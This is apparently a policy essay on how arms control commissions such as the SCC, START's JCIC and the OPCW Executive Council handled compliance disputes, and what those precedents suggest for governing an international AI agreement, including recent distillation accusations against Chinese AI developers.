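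Later treaties used shorter mandates with stronger verbs. Under Article XV of START, the parties would meet in their commission, the JCIC, to resolve compliance questions, agree on measures to improve the treaty's "viability and effectiveness", and resolve how the treaty applied to a new kind of strategic arm. The INF Treaty had already given its commission the first two tasks, and New START's commission had a similar list. "Resolve" is firmer than "consider", but none of these treaties gave anyone the power to impose a resolution. START's third task was an improvement for a treaty about technology because it gave the parties an agreed place to discuss weapons the drafters had not foreseen.

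### Who sits on it, and who instructs them

Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy, an executive secretary and advisers to the SCC, and chose the number, specialities and home agencies of its staff. Graybeal, a US commissioner, had spent fourteen years at the CIA working on foreign missiles and space activities before he joined the US arms control agency. His deputy was a general, and until the hearing in 1979 every US deputy commissioner was a general or an admiral. The Soviet Union did the reverse, with a general as commissioner and a civilian as deputy. The American delegation included a senior intelligence officer who advised the commissioner on how to discuss a case without revealing how the United States had learned of it.

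These people understood the weapons, but they did not act independently. According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), the American side operated on instructions approved by the president, and these could be very tight. The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission* (1972) records a meeting in December 1972 at which Graybeal and a Soviet negotiator, V. V. Smolin, discussed the draft regulations. Smolin's delegation would accept paragraph 8 (probably the privacy rule in paragraph 8 of the final text) if the Americans dropped the label "Joint Draft Text" and a note that the delegations had agreed subject to approval at home. Graybeal replied that he had no latitude on the point. One of the Americans suggested, half joking, that they sign the Memorandum and treat the regulations as informal guidelines.

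Delegates controlled this closely are slow, and they cannot agree to a compromise that they think is technically sound if their governments dislike it. The advantage was that an answer given in the SCC came from the government. Graybeal had the impression that sensitive American questions reached the highest level in Moscow before his counterpart replied.

Staffing would be harder for AI. The United States could find missile experts in its armed services and intelligence agencies, but most people who have trained a very large AI model work for companies. A delegation might have to borrow advisers from the firm whose project is in dispute, or from that firm's competitors. A government could avoid this by building its own staff, but it would need to start well before the first case.

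### Calling a meeting

The Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) met at least twice a year in Geneva, and either commissioner could call an extra session after "reasonable notice". Under its 1973 regulations, the commissioners took turns presiding and could write to each other between sessions. They were supposed to announce subjects in advance when possible, but either could raise anything within the commission's competence at a meeting, so neither government could prevent discussion of an awkward subject. Because sessions were regular, the governments could also ask questions without creating a diplomatic event. The INF Treaty, by contrast, provided only for meetings on request.

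START replaced reasonable notice with fixed periods. Under the US State Department's *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, either side could request a regular session by listing its questions and proposing a date and place. The other side had 14 days to respond, and the session had to begin within 30 days of the proposed date. The parties could add new questions during a session, or just before it, only by agreement. These rules were stricter than the SCC's practice, but they gave each delegation time to bring the right experts.

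For an urgent compliance concern, a party could call a special session. Its request had to describe the concern, including the kind of weapon involved, and could propose a way of settling it, such as a visit "with special right of access" to the suspected place. The other party had seven days to accept the proposed date or offer one no more than ten days later. It could also accept the visit or propose another method, and if the two sides agreed on a method, they could skip the session. A special session could last no more than 30 days, so it would end, at the latest, about 40 days after the date the complaining party first proposed.

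These deadlines required the parties to meet but not to settle their dispute. The protocol did not provide for a ruling if the two sides still disagreed on the thirtieth day, and the accused party could refuse a visit.

The START commission also began work long before its treaty took effect. The protocol applied provisionally, for renewable periods, from the day of signature in July 1991, while START itself entered into force only in December 1994. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Joint Statement on Designations for Parking Sites* (1991), which deals with the minor matter of labelling parking places for missiles on trains, dates from 19 December 1991, three years before the treaty took effect. Under the 1974 limit on nuclear tests, by contrast, the exchange of calibration data had to wait for ratification. An AI agreement could use provisional application to begin settling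 technical definitions while legislatures were still debating it.

### Secrecy and its price

Paragraph 8 of the SCC's regulations required the commission to conduct its proceedings in private and barred it from publishing them without both commissioners' express consent. Buchheim defended the rule to the Senate committee in September 1979, though he admitted that it conflicted with the American preference for openness and that he had no complete answer to people who disliked it. He said the SCC had worked rather well and that, in his opinion, privacy had contributed substantially to that. He added that the executive branch told six congressional committees about any specific understandings the SCC reached, and that governments normally negotiate in private, as the SCC was doing without an end date.

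Graybeal added that privacy let the sides clear up ambiguous situations before outsiders concluded that there had been a violation and that the agreements were falling apart. Moscow cared enough about the rule to raise the privacy of the proceedings as a compliance issue. Buchheim said that Soviet officials would tolerate almost any language in private, even the word "cheating", but did not take it well in public.

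Both men had run the American side of the commission, so they were not neutral judges of its methods, and there was no open version of the SCC to compare it with. Their account is still plausible, because a government can correct an honest mistake more easily if the correction does not look like a public surrender.

Secrecy made it harder to reassure the American public. Melvin Laird, a former US secretary of defense, had criticised Soviet conduct in an issue of *Reader's Digest* that sold 25 million copies by one senator's count, and in a later article he accused the Soviet Union of flagrantly violating its treaties. Graybeal thought Laird had stretched the facts considerably, but he explained this in a closed session to senators who then had to reassure voters without repeating the details. The administration had released short public accounts of the cases, but Senator Edmund Muskie complained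 that general assurances left the public "hanging", because people were more inclined to believe a specific charge when nobody gave a specific answer.

Congress did not see everything either. Senator John Glenn asked whether the intelligence committee learned of matters that officials had considered raising in the SCC and then dropped. Buchheim said not to his knowledge, unless the information turned up in monitoring reports. The committees received the understandings reached in the SCC, but had no regular way to learn that an administration had kept quiet about a suspicious act to protect a treaty it had just persuaded the Senate to accept. Glenn suspected that administrations would do this. Graybeal thought they would not, because an unanswered question would fester and undermine the agreement.

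The meaning of paragraph 8 was also somewhat uncertain. Graybeal told the committee that the negotiators had made clear that no commissioner could veto publication by his own government if that government considered publication to be in its interest. Senator Frank Church, who was chairing, had understood the rule to require the consent of both sides. Graybeal said that no issue had yet tested this.

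He also suggested keeping the discussions private but reconsidering whether to publish the results, a compromise that START largely adopted. The JCIC's work was confidential unless the commission agreed otherwise, but the documents recording its agreements were public unless it decided to withhold them. It withheld a few, including one that corrected the coordinates of missile facilities.

This arrangement would suit AI fairly well. Scher and colleagues list as a drawback of their own proposal that verification could leak sensitive information, and a public account of a disputed training method might teach other developers how to use it. The commission could publish the rule it had agreed on and keep the method secret, although some rules would be hard to state without describing the methods they cover.

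### From two parties to five

The collapse of the Soviet Union left weapons covered by START in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. All four joined the United States as parties to the treaty in 1992. The existing procedure was written for two governments, so the US State Department's *Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission Agreement Number 1*, signed that October, rewrote it for five.

Any two parties could now hold a session if one of them was the United States. A successor state that did not want to send its own delegation could authorise another to represent it. Special sessions were still limited to disputes between the original two sides. The United States could call one about any of the four successors, and each of them could call one about the United States, but the successors could not call one about each other.

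Every agreement still needed the consent of all five, which might have let an absent or indifferent government hold up routine business. The negotiators therefore counted silence as consent. Once the United States and at least one other party had signed a text, the United States sent it to the rest, who had 30 days to accept it or explain their objections in writing. If a government did neither, the agreement bound it. If it objected, it had to attend the next session unless the parties resolved the objection first. A signatory could suspend the silence rule for a particular agreement if it gave its reasons. Parties that had consented could follow an agreement while they waited for the others, as long as the agreement did not alter anyone's rights or obligations under the treaty.

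Under an accompanying joint statement, governments that had stayed silent did not have to carry out the practical activities in the agreement under the circumstances that existed when the others signed it. They were also not responsible if the signatories failed to carry them out. The parties soon used the new procedure. In November 1992, only the United States, Russia and Ukraine initialled three joint statements, leaving Belarus and Kazakhstan to consent through the procedure.

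In 1997 the same five governments wrote similar new regulations for the SCC. Under Standing Consultative Commission (1997), a government that objected to an agreement and then missed the next session would lose its objection unless it renewed the objection in writing before that session closed. These regulations depended on a memorandum about the ABM Treaty's parties that never entered into force, so they were never tested in practice.

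An AI agreement with many members could use the silence rule for technical matters. Every government would keep a veto but would have to do some work to use it. But a small country without AI specialists might be bound by a text that nobody there had understood.

### What the commission could change by itself

Amending START required the same ratification procedures as the original treaty, including a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. The drafters did not want to repeat that process just to correct a misprint, so they let the parties use the commission to change the JCIC protocol itself, as long as the change did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". The commission's power to improve the treaty's viability and effectiveness covered technical changes elsewhere.

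The results took two main forms. The parties signed numbered agreements, which added to or corrected the treaty's protocols and data. They also initialled joint statements, which usually recorded a shared understanding, such as the hour at which a period counted in days begins. A joint statement could be binding too if it recorded an agreement.

The line between technical and substantive was not always obvious. Agreement Number 2, titled "corrections", replaced a word in the Russian text and reduced the number of American training launchers in the database from 11 to 10. It also exempted silo training launchers from inspection, which a joint statement of the same day described as one of the few exceptions to the rule that inspectors could inspect everything within a site's boundary. The exemption may well have been harmless, but the parties themselves decided that it could go through the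 commission, and the protocol provided no outside check on that decision.

The SCC had worked in much the same way. Graybeal told the senators that its 1974 dismantling procedures were legally binding but set no new limits, so the administration sent them to congressional committees for information and did not ask for the Senate's consent. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar shortcut for administrative and technical changes to its annexes. A change recommended by the Executive Council takes effect unless a member state objects within 90 days.

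None of these procedures would have let an official change a central limit of the treaty, but the MIRI draft's Director-General could change the FLOP limits under an emergency power. Senators who ratified such an agreement would be consenting in advance to limits they had not seen, which is another reason to cap the size of each change.

### A council of 41 states

The Chemical Weapons Convention has too many members for all of them to negotiate every question, so it divides the work among three bodies. The Conference of the States Parties includes every member and is the principal organ. It elects the 41 members of the Executive Council for two-year terms. The Technical Secretariat carries out inspections and prepares the information the other two bodies act on.

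Seats on the Council are divided by region. Africa and Asia have nine each, Eastern Europe five, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, and the group of Western European and other states ten. The last seat alternates between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean. Within each region, the convention reserves some seats for the countries with the most significant chemical industries, so the states with the most to inspect usually have a seat. An AI agreement could similarly reserve seats for countries with large numbers of AI chips.

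According to the OPCW's *Executive Council*, the Council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority and procedural matters by a simple majority, but has generally sought consensus in practice. The convention counts majorities against all members, including those that are absent or abstain, so a decision of substance needs 28 votes and 14 members can block one by withholding theirs. No regional group has enough seats to block a decision alone. If members disagree about whether a matter is substantive, they treat it as substantive, so a bare majority cannot pass a serious matter by calling it procedural.

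A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council, or 31 members, vote to stop it. Neither the requesting state nor the suspected state takes part in the decision. A suspected government therefore needs 31 other members to vote against the inspection, whereas under START it could decline a visit on its own.

Unlike the SCC's advisers, the Technical Secretariat's staff may not take instructions from any government. They sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, because inspectors see inside commercial chemical plants. The Secretariat has no vote in the Council. The people who establish what happened are therefore separate from the governments that decide what to do about it. A member that dislikes a finding has to dispute the evidence or win over other members.

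### Two members with a veto each

Scher and colleagues start their Executive Council with only the United States and China. They argue that the agreement will be more responsive if fewer parties have to approve a change, and that power over it should reflect each state's importance in AI. They expect the Council to expand to other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. The Netherlands, which makes essential equipment for chip factories, would be an obvious candidate.

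The rule of consensus is simple, and neither government is likely to accept less than a veto. But it creates a problem when one member accuses the other. If the accused member votes, it can block any finding against itself. If it has to stand aside, as in a vote on a challenge inspection, its accuser decides the case alone. Neither arrangement produces a judgement that the other side would respect. Between Washington and Beijing, the Council would in practice be a consultative commission much like the SCC, whatever its formal powers.

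The Council could have considerable power over countries other than the United States and China. Those two could together confirm a violation by a third country and start enforcement, and that country would have no seat and no vote. Any member of the OPCW, by contrast, can expect a turn on its Council. The draft is meant to bring in nearly every state, and some might balk at these terms.

If the Council had a third member, the accused could stand aside and a finding would still need the agreement of two governments. But each superpower could then be judged by its main rival and one other country, and if new members also had vetoes, ordinary decisions would be harder to reach. The Council could keep consensus for changes to the rules and decide on violations by a majority vote that excludes the accused, but this would remove the protection that makes the agreement acceptable to the two powers.

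The draft's Coalition Technical Body has more authority than the OPCW's Technical Secretariat because it has a list of permitted training methods and can pause runs. The SCC had no joint staff, only two national delegations. The Technical Body's experts can act quickly, but either Council member can veto their decisions, so a government could overrule them after they stop its own project. A better rule might require both members' agreement to overturn a pause, while letting either veto an exception that loosens the limits.

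| | SCC | START commission | OPCW Executive Council | MIRI draft's Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 2 governments | 2, then 5 governments | 41 of 193 states, elected by region | United States and China at first |
| Experts | National advisers under instructions | National advisers under instructions | Independent Technical Secretariat | Coalition Technical Body, subject to veto |
| How it decides | Both must agree | All must consent; after 1992, silence can count as consent | Two-thirds on substance; consensus in practice | Consensus |
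| Openness | Private unless both agree to publish | Talks private, most agreements public | Confidentiality rules bind the staff | Leaks recognised as a cost of verification |
| Makes easy | Frank questions and quiet corrections | Routine technical changes without new ratification | Acting against the wishes of one member | Fast joint action against third countries |
| Makes hard | Reassuring the public; settling a case one side will not settle | Overcoming a determined objection | Speed; keeping regional politics out of a technical case | Any finding against either of its two members |

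## Raising a case: national findings and public compliance reports

A commission hears only the cases that a government decides to bring. Before a government brings one, its officials have noticed an activity, debated what it was, compared it with the treaty and decided that it is worth asking about. In a commission of two members, each with a veto, this internal review is also the closest that most cases will come to a judgement.

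### From a suspicion to the table

Specialists distinguish monitoring, which is gathering data about an activity that a treaty covers, from verification. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* explains that verification is a judgement at the political level about whether the other party is complying. An analyst can report that a silo has grown wider without deciding whether the treaty allows it.

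*Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, describes the American procedure in the 1970s. Intelligence agencies checked what they had collected against the agreement's provisions. If they saw possible non-compliance, a National Security Council working group that handled SCC business sent the president a recommendation, and he decided whether to raise the matter. The American commissioner then put the question to his Soviet counterpart, using instructions the president had approved.

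Later administrations rearranged the committees but kept the sequence. Reagan created a senior group under his national security adviser. By 2005 an interagency working group oversaw the analysis, according to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance With Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2005). Under the current process, described in the report's 2023 edition, the State Department prepares the findings, the Director of National Intelligence must concur, and the Defense and Energy departments and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give their views.

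Involving so many agencies probably filters out some weak cases. It also takes time, and the agencies may disagree, as they did in 1987 over Soviet test yields.

The instructions could settle much before the delegations met. The U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*, a collection of official documents, includes instructions from the late 1980s for two disputes over Soviet radars. For the radar near Krasnoyarsk, the American delegates were to seek the demolition of the buildings and the explosive destruction of their foundations. They could consider other Soviet proposals, but they had to reject any offer merely to remove the equipment and any trade for the American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. A delegation with such instructions knows what it can accept but has little room to explore compromises that officials in Washington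 had not considered.

### Too early, too late or in public

A government that acts on the first signs of a violation may be wrong. It also reveals what its satellites can see, which may help the other side hide the activity better. It loses less by asking a question than by making an accusation on thin evidence, which is harder to take back. This is why the SCC's mandate to discuss "ambiguous" situations was useful.

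Waiting also carries risks. The other side goes on building, and the more it has spent, the less willing it will be to stop. It may also take silence for acceptance. In August 1983 the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* complained that the Reagan administration had been "strangely silent" about a new Soviet radar. By the following January the administration could reply that it had raised the radar and six other matters with Moscow. Outsiders could not know about such exchanges while they were going on, so a government that asks in private has to accept being called passive.

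The commission's calendar could add to the delay. The CIA's list of the SCC's first eight sessions shows one ending on 29 October 1975 and the next opening on 29 March 1976. The commissioners could use diplomatic channels between sessions or ask for an extra one, but a suspicion that arose in November might well have waited five months for a regular meeting. A developer could start and finish a large AI training run in that time.

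A public accusation puts pressure on the accused government, but also gives it a reason to deny everything. In December 1987, less than a week before Reagan and Gorbachev were due to meet in Washington, the Reagan administration sent Congress a new charge that the Soviet Union had moved two radars from a missile defence test range to an electronics plant at Gomel (Los Angeles Times, 1987). Moscow angrily denied it. The two governments were already quarrelling that day over an exchange of data for the INF Treaty, which their leaders were about to sign. The summit went ahead, but the charge had turned a technical question about some radar parts into a public test of Soviet good faith.

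### The reports that began in 1984

The Gomel charge appeared in a national compliance report, a government's own published finding on whether other states keep their agreements. The US government had published accounts of compliance cases before, but its reports in the 1980s made accusations. The summary of allegations against the Soviet Union that the US arms control agency gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in February 1978 was instead meant to allay critics' fears, according to the Heritage Foundation.

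Through the Arms Control and Disarmament Act for fiscal year 1984, Congress required the president to report on the Soviet Union's compliance with its agreements. Reagan sent the first report on 23 January 1984, and the Reagan Library (1984) holds his letter and a fact sheet with the findings. The defence authorisation act for the following year called for classified and unclassified versions, and another law led to a further report in December 1985. Section 403 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act now requires a report every year, which must also cover American compliance.

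Some of the pressure came from people who thought the administration was too mild. A presidential advisory committee had written a much harsher review of Soviet conduct since 1958. According to Time's *A report on arms infractions*, Reagan held it for ten months, saying he had not had time to study it, and then sent it to Congress without a formal endorsement during the 1984 election campaign.

The reports graded their findings. Reagan's February 1985 *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* confirmed some of the earlier grades, raised two, and added new cases, including one in which the Soviet Union was complying.

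| Subject | January 1984 | February 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxin and chemical weapons | violation | violation |
| Notice of a large military exercise | violation of a political commitment | violation |
| Encryption of missile test data | violation | violation |
| Radar near Krasnoyarsk | almost certainly a violation | violation |
| SS-X-25 as a second new missile type | probable violation | violation |
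| Deployment of the SS-16 missile | probable violation | probable violation |
| Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | likely violation | likely violation |
| Mobile parts for missile defence | not covered | evidence ambiguous |
| Reuse of dismantled missile sites | not covered | in compliance |

The SS-X-25 case illustrates how the grading worked. SALT II allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile, and the Soviet Union had already named a different missile. A missile counted as new if it differed from existing types by more than 5 percent in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, the payload it can carry), or if it had a different number of stages or kind of propellant. The Soviet Union argued that the SS-X-25 was not a new type. But if it was an existing type, its re-entry vehicle, the part that carries the warhead down, had to weigh at least half the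 throw-weight. This rule was meant to stop a party from quickly converting a single-warhead missile to carry several. The administration calculated that the SS-X-25 failed this test, so accepting the Soviet argument on the first charge would have meant finding a violation on the second.

This was clever and may have been correct. However, the administration rated the new-type charge only "probable" in 1984 and called the other an outright violation, although that charge rested on data from a single test flight. The Soviet Union was also encrypting test data, which made both charges harder to check.

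The lower grades did not make clear how much stronger one finding was than another. On the nuclear tests, the fact sheet described the evidence as ambiguous and the government as "unable to reach a definitive conclusion", but still found a "likely" violation. It used nearly the same language about the SS-16 to support a "probable" one. Time ignored the differences between grades and summed up the January report as citing seven "likely" violations, although the administration had stated several of them without qualification.

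The legal position was also complicated, because the United States had made clear in 1981 that it would not ratify SALT II. The fact sheet therefore treated Soviet acts before that date as breaches of a legal duty not to defeat the purpose of a signed treaty, and later acts as breaches of a political commitment. The Federation of American Scientists, which published a critique of the report, called it "a tricky business" to accuse another country of violating a treaty that one has refused to ratify.

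The current wording is better. In the 2023 report, a "violation" is an act that the United States has determined to be contrary to a legal obligation. A "compliance concern" is a case in which the government has not yet decided, because the facts or the law are uncertain. For political commitments, the report generally uses "adherence" instead of "compliance". "Concern" still covers a wide range of cases. For example, the U.S. State Department says the evidence does not support a finding that Myanmar violated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it remains concerned about the country's lack of openness over past nuclear work.

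### Charges in return

The Soviet Union answered the 1984 report with public complaints about American compliance. In June 1985 Reagan announced that the United States would keep to SALT II as long as Moscow showed comparable restraint. The Soviet government replied through its news agency that Washington was "crawling" out of the treaty instead of renouncing it entirely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*. Moscow could also use the American radars at Thule and Fylingdales to bargain over its own, which is presumably why the American instructions ruled out a trade.

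Russia continued the practice under later treaties. It complained about American inspection procedures and a silo test launcher under the INF Treaty, and about missile tests, telemetry and the equipping of heavy bombers under START. The parties settled some of these complaints in the START commission and through diplomatic channels, and had been discussing others since 1995. In its 2005 report, the U.S. State Department admitted to occasional errors, which it said it had acknowledged and corrected, but it determined that the United States was in full compliance on each Russian complaint.

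It may have been right every time, but a government that assesses both its rival's conduct and its own is unlikely to convince the rival. A Russian national report would have had the same problem. Each side can keep publishing findings without persuading the other, whereas a commission at least requires them to meet and answer the same question.

### Did the reports help the commission or weaken it?

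The administration said it published its findings because private consultation had not been enough. The 1984 fact sheet states that the United States had discussed all seven matters with the Soviet Union, in the SCC and through other diplomatic channels, and that Moscow had neither met basic American concerns nor stopped the activities. Reagan also argued that a strong consensus in Congress would help American negotiators obtain corrections. A presidential directive, the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, adds that the reports together gave a clear picture of a continuing pattern. A commission that takes one case at a time could easily miss such a pattern.

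The U.S. State Department later argued more generally that detecting a violation is pointless without consequences, since nothing else will make violators and potential violators take the rules seriously. The reports include concerns as well as firm findings because policymakers also need to hear about possible violations before the government is certain. On this view, publicity gives the other side a reason to offer something in private.

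Gloria Duffy, an American arms control scholar, and Loukiantzev describe 1981 to 1987 as a period of controversy over past agreements more than progress towards new ones. They nevertheless name the SCC, and the consultations under a US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, as mechanisms that had been productive. If they are right, the SCC itself was sound, but in the 1980s the governments were unwilling to use it to reach a settlement. The Federation of American Scientists similarly thought that none of the 1984 charges was beyond resolution, and that suspicious activities are easy to find under any complicated treaty.

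The reports could also be lopsided. In 1992 the Senate asked for a report that would weigh violations against acts of compliance by their military significance. The administration's March 1993 report had eleven pages on violations, about two on compliance and about one on the overall balance. Hafemeister, who had worked on the request as a Senate staff member and so had a stake in it, complains that the report even omitted the number of missiles the Soviet Union had destroyed under the INF Treaty. It had destroyed 1,846, which could carry 3,154 warheads.

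That report found, among other violations, that the Soviet Union had moved missiles on their launchers outside the sites where the treaty allowed it. The Soviet Union had itself notified the United States of nearly 200 such trips. The two sides discussed this in the INF commission, and the Soviet Union changed its practice. A reader who saw only the heading would have counted a violation without learning that the commission had dealt with it as intended.

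The critics have a stronger case against the way the reports presented the findings than against publication itself. The administration said it had already tried private talks on every case in the first report, and no one can know whether further silence would have produced a better answer. But a public charge is slow to correct. Washington took six years to withdraw the one about nuclear tests. A government that publishes is therefore better placed if it has asked in private first, says plainly how confident it is, and reports the cases that the commission has settled.

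Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, reviewed the whole series of reports in *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020). He argued that Moscow's record closely tracked changes in the wider security environment. Washington's readiness to make accusations may have tracked those changes too, which makes it difficult to use the reports as a neutral measure of Soviet and Russian conduct.

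### New START: when one side will not meet

All of this assumed that both governments would at least come to the commission, an assumption that failed under New START. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, provided for inspections on both territories and set up the Bilateral Consultative Commission.

In March 2020 the two governments suspended inspections because of the pandemic. The commission last met in October 2021. In August 2022, when the United States wanted inspections to resume, Russia withdrew its sites from inspection, arguing that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working in the United States on equal terms. The United States denied that these obstacles existed. A commission can settle practical disputes of this kind, and the two sides arranged a session in Cairo for the end of November. Russia postponed it at the last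 moment and did not agree to a new date.

On 31 January 2023 the U.S. State Department reported to Congress that Russia was violating New START by refusing inspections and refusing to convene the treaty's commission within the required time. The report did not find that Russia had exceeded the warhead limit, although the loss of inspections made compliance with that limit harder to confirm. The violation findings came in a separate report, which the Senate had required when it approved the treaty. The department appended such a report to its general survey that April.

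The facts of the second charge were hardly in dispute, since the commission was plainly not meeting. But violations were usually raised in the commission itself, which Russia refused to attend, so the United States could only make its case through diplomatic notes and a public finding.

Russia, for its part, had long argued that the American method of converting some B-52H bombers and submarine missile launchers did not properly remove them from the treaty's count. The U.S. State Department maintained in 2023 that the conversions fully complied with the treaty. By staying away from the commission, Russia gave up a forum where it could have argued its own case.

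Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty, though the Russian government said it would keep to the numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and later responded by withholding data and notifications from Russia. The commission had not met again by the time the treaty expired in February 2026.

The public finding should not be blamed for this. Russia had stopped inspections and cancelled the session before the United States published anything, and Putin tied the suspension to American support for Ukraine. But the finding did not bring Russia back either. An obligation to meet is easy to write and check, but it protects a commission only while both governments want something from the treaty. Negotiators might be able to limit the damage by keeping data exchanges separate from meetings, so that the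 failure of one does not immediately end the other.

### Two national verdicts on an AI agreement

National findings would remain central to an AI agreement under the MIRI draft, because the United States and China would each run their own verification. The Coalition Technical Body would have to give both countries all the compliance information it received or produced, unfiltered, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. Scher and colleagues expect that both governments would insist on doing their own analysis.

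Sharing the data would improve on the practice with missiles. Washington could support some charges by citing inspection records that Beijing already held, without exposing a spy or a satellite. Neither government could easily claim that the international staff had hidden something. The two governments might still reach different verdicts, because the draft does not oblige them to share their own intelligence.

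The rule could also conflict with the protection of AI models. The technical staff can demand copies of a model during and after a monitored training run. Under another article, parties will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. If a copy of a model counts as compliance information, the staff would have to hand it over under one article and refuse under the other. Drafters would need to settle this before any company let inspectors in.

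A government that raised a case would have to send its complaint to the accused government, the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time, and the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge it. This leaves little room to ask about a concern privately first. The difference is small between the United States and China while they are the only members of the Council, but other countries would have to explain themselves in front of both from the start.

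The accuser could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the Council approved it, the host would have 24 hours to grant access. Either superpower could veto an inspection of its own territory, but it could not block the other's finding.

Such a finding would have greater consequences than the American reports did. The draft presumes that unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. If there is "credible evidence" of such work, a state may take protective action as a last resort, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. In an emergency, one government's reading of the evidence could therefore be enough to start a cyber operation or an airstrike. The draft does not define "credible" or provide any grades below it. To avoid repeating the 1984 confusion over "likely" and "probable", an AI agreement should define its grades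 in advance. It should let a government ask a question on a low grade but require a much higher one for anything that could start a war.

### The distillation accusations

American companies and officials have already accused Chinese developers of copying US models through distillation. No treaty restricted the practice, and the companies complained that the developers had broken their terms of use. Still, the dispute gives some idea of how a case under a treaty might begin.

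In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, spoke of "substantial evidence". Neither OpenAI nor Sacks published the evidence. In April a committee of the US House of Representatives called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation, wording similar to the grades used in the reports of the 1980s.

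DeepSeek gave a partial answer that September, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company said that R1 had not learned its reasoning by copying examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that R1's base model had trained on web pages, some of which contained text from OpenAI's models. Both sides could therefore be partly right, depending on whether accidental copying counts.

In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee that people linked to DeepSeek had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Later that month Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

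| Company | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | more than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 |

Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. The accused companies did not immediately respond to reporters. Some critics replied that American developers had also built their models on other people's work without permission, and pointed to the $1.5 billion Anthropic had agreed to pay authors over pirated books.

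By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for only about 1 percent of the traffic. The numbers also measure only what left Anthropic's servers, not how the companies used the answers. The companies could have used them to train a model, to test one or for something else. To find out, an investigator would need the training records, which are in China.

Intelligence agencies made the first detection in the missile cases, but here private companies did, using their own logs, and they were competitors of the firms they accused. To turn such a charge into a national finding, a government would have to check it independently. The company might be reluctant to hand over its evidence, because explaining how it caught the fraudulent users would help future ones avoid detection.

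The United States and China had no joint commission to take up the accusations. In such a commission, the United States could have given China the suspect account details in confidence and asked who controlled them. China could have put that question to its companies and asked how sure the Americans were. Instead, the accusers made their case to newspapers and a congressional committee, where nobody could require the Chinese companies to answer or the American companies to show their evidence.

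## Clarifying ambiguous cases in private: the Standing Consultative Commission in the 1970s

The SCC took up its first compliance questions in early 1975, when the United States called a special session in Geneva. Kissinger (1975), in a briefing paper for President Ford's National Security Council titled *Meeting of the National Security Council*, reported that the Americans had just raised four issues there and that the press was already speculating about some of them. A declassified conversation record in the Ford Presidential Library lists what were evidently the same four: the size of the SS-19 missile, the possible testing of an air-defence radar against missiles, some new silos, and concealment. The participants also faced opposition at home from Senator Henry Jackson, who was collecting loopholes in the 1972 agreements to use against the outline of SALT II that the two countries' leaders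 had settled at Vladivostok.

By mid-1979 the United States had raised eight questions and the Soviet Union six. The fullest public account of them is the State Department's July 1979 report, *Compliance with SALT I Agreements* (SALT I comprised the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement). The Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed the report with the record of its secret hearing. The Carter administration issued the report a month after signing SALT II, when it needed the Senate's consent to the treaty, so the report's descriptions of how the cases ended should be read with some care.

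### Fourteen questions

| Raised by | Question | Kind of ambiguity | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | New silos at Soviet missile fields | Fact: what the silos were for | Explained as launch-control centres |
| United States | SS-19 missiles in silos for light missiles | Rule: no agreed size for a "heavy" missile | Unresolved in the SCC; moved to the SALT II talks |
| United States | Air-defence radar tracking ballistic missiles | Fact and rule: the radar's purpose, and what counted as a test | Practice stopped; rule clarified in 1978 |
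| United States | Growing concealment of weapons work | Rule: how much covering the agreements allowed | Growth stopped |
| United States | Soviet report on dismantling surplus ABM test launchers | Fact: the report did not match the sites | Unresolved; the United States put its objection on record |
| United States | New ABM radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula | Rule: which places counted as test ranges | Rule clarified |
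| United States | Late dismantling of old missile launchers | Little: the Soviet side admitted the delay | Practice corrected |
| United States | Net over a silo at a test range | Rule: whether the concealment ban applied | Practice stopped; no agreement on the rule |
| Soviet Union | Shelters over Minuteman missile silos | Rule: what made concealment "deliberate" | Practice reduced in 1977 and stopped in 1979 |
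| Soviet Union | 177 retired Atlas and Titan I launchers | Rule: whether the dismantling procedures covered them | Unresolved in the SCC; SALT II excluded them |
| Soviet Union | Radar on Shemya Island, Alaska | Fact: the radar's purpose | Explained |
| Soviet Union | Press reports and US publications about SCC business | Rule: what privacy required | Unresolved; each side restated its position |
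| Soviet Union | Dismantling of an ABM radar site in Montana | Fact: one detail of the work | Explained, with photographs |
| Soviet Union | New American early-warning radars | Fact: the radars' purpose | Explained, with technical data |

Four of the cases ended with an explanation. In five, the government being questioned stopped or cut back what it was doing, and one of these also produced a clearer rule. The Kamchatka case produced only a clearer rule. The commission did not settle the other four, although the SALT II negotiators later dealt with two of them.

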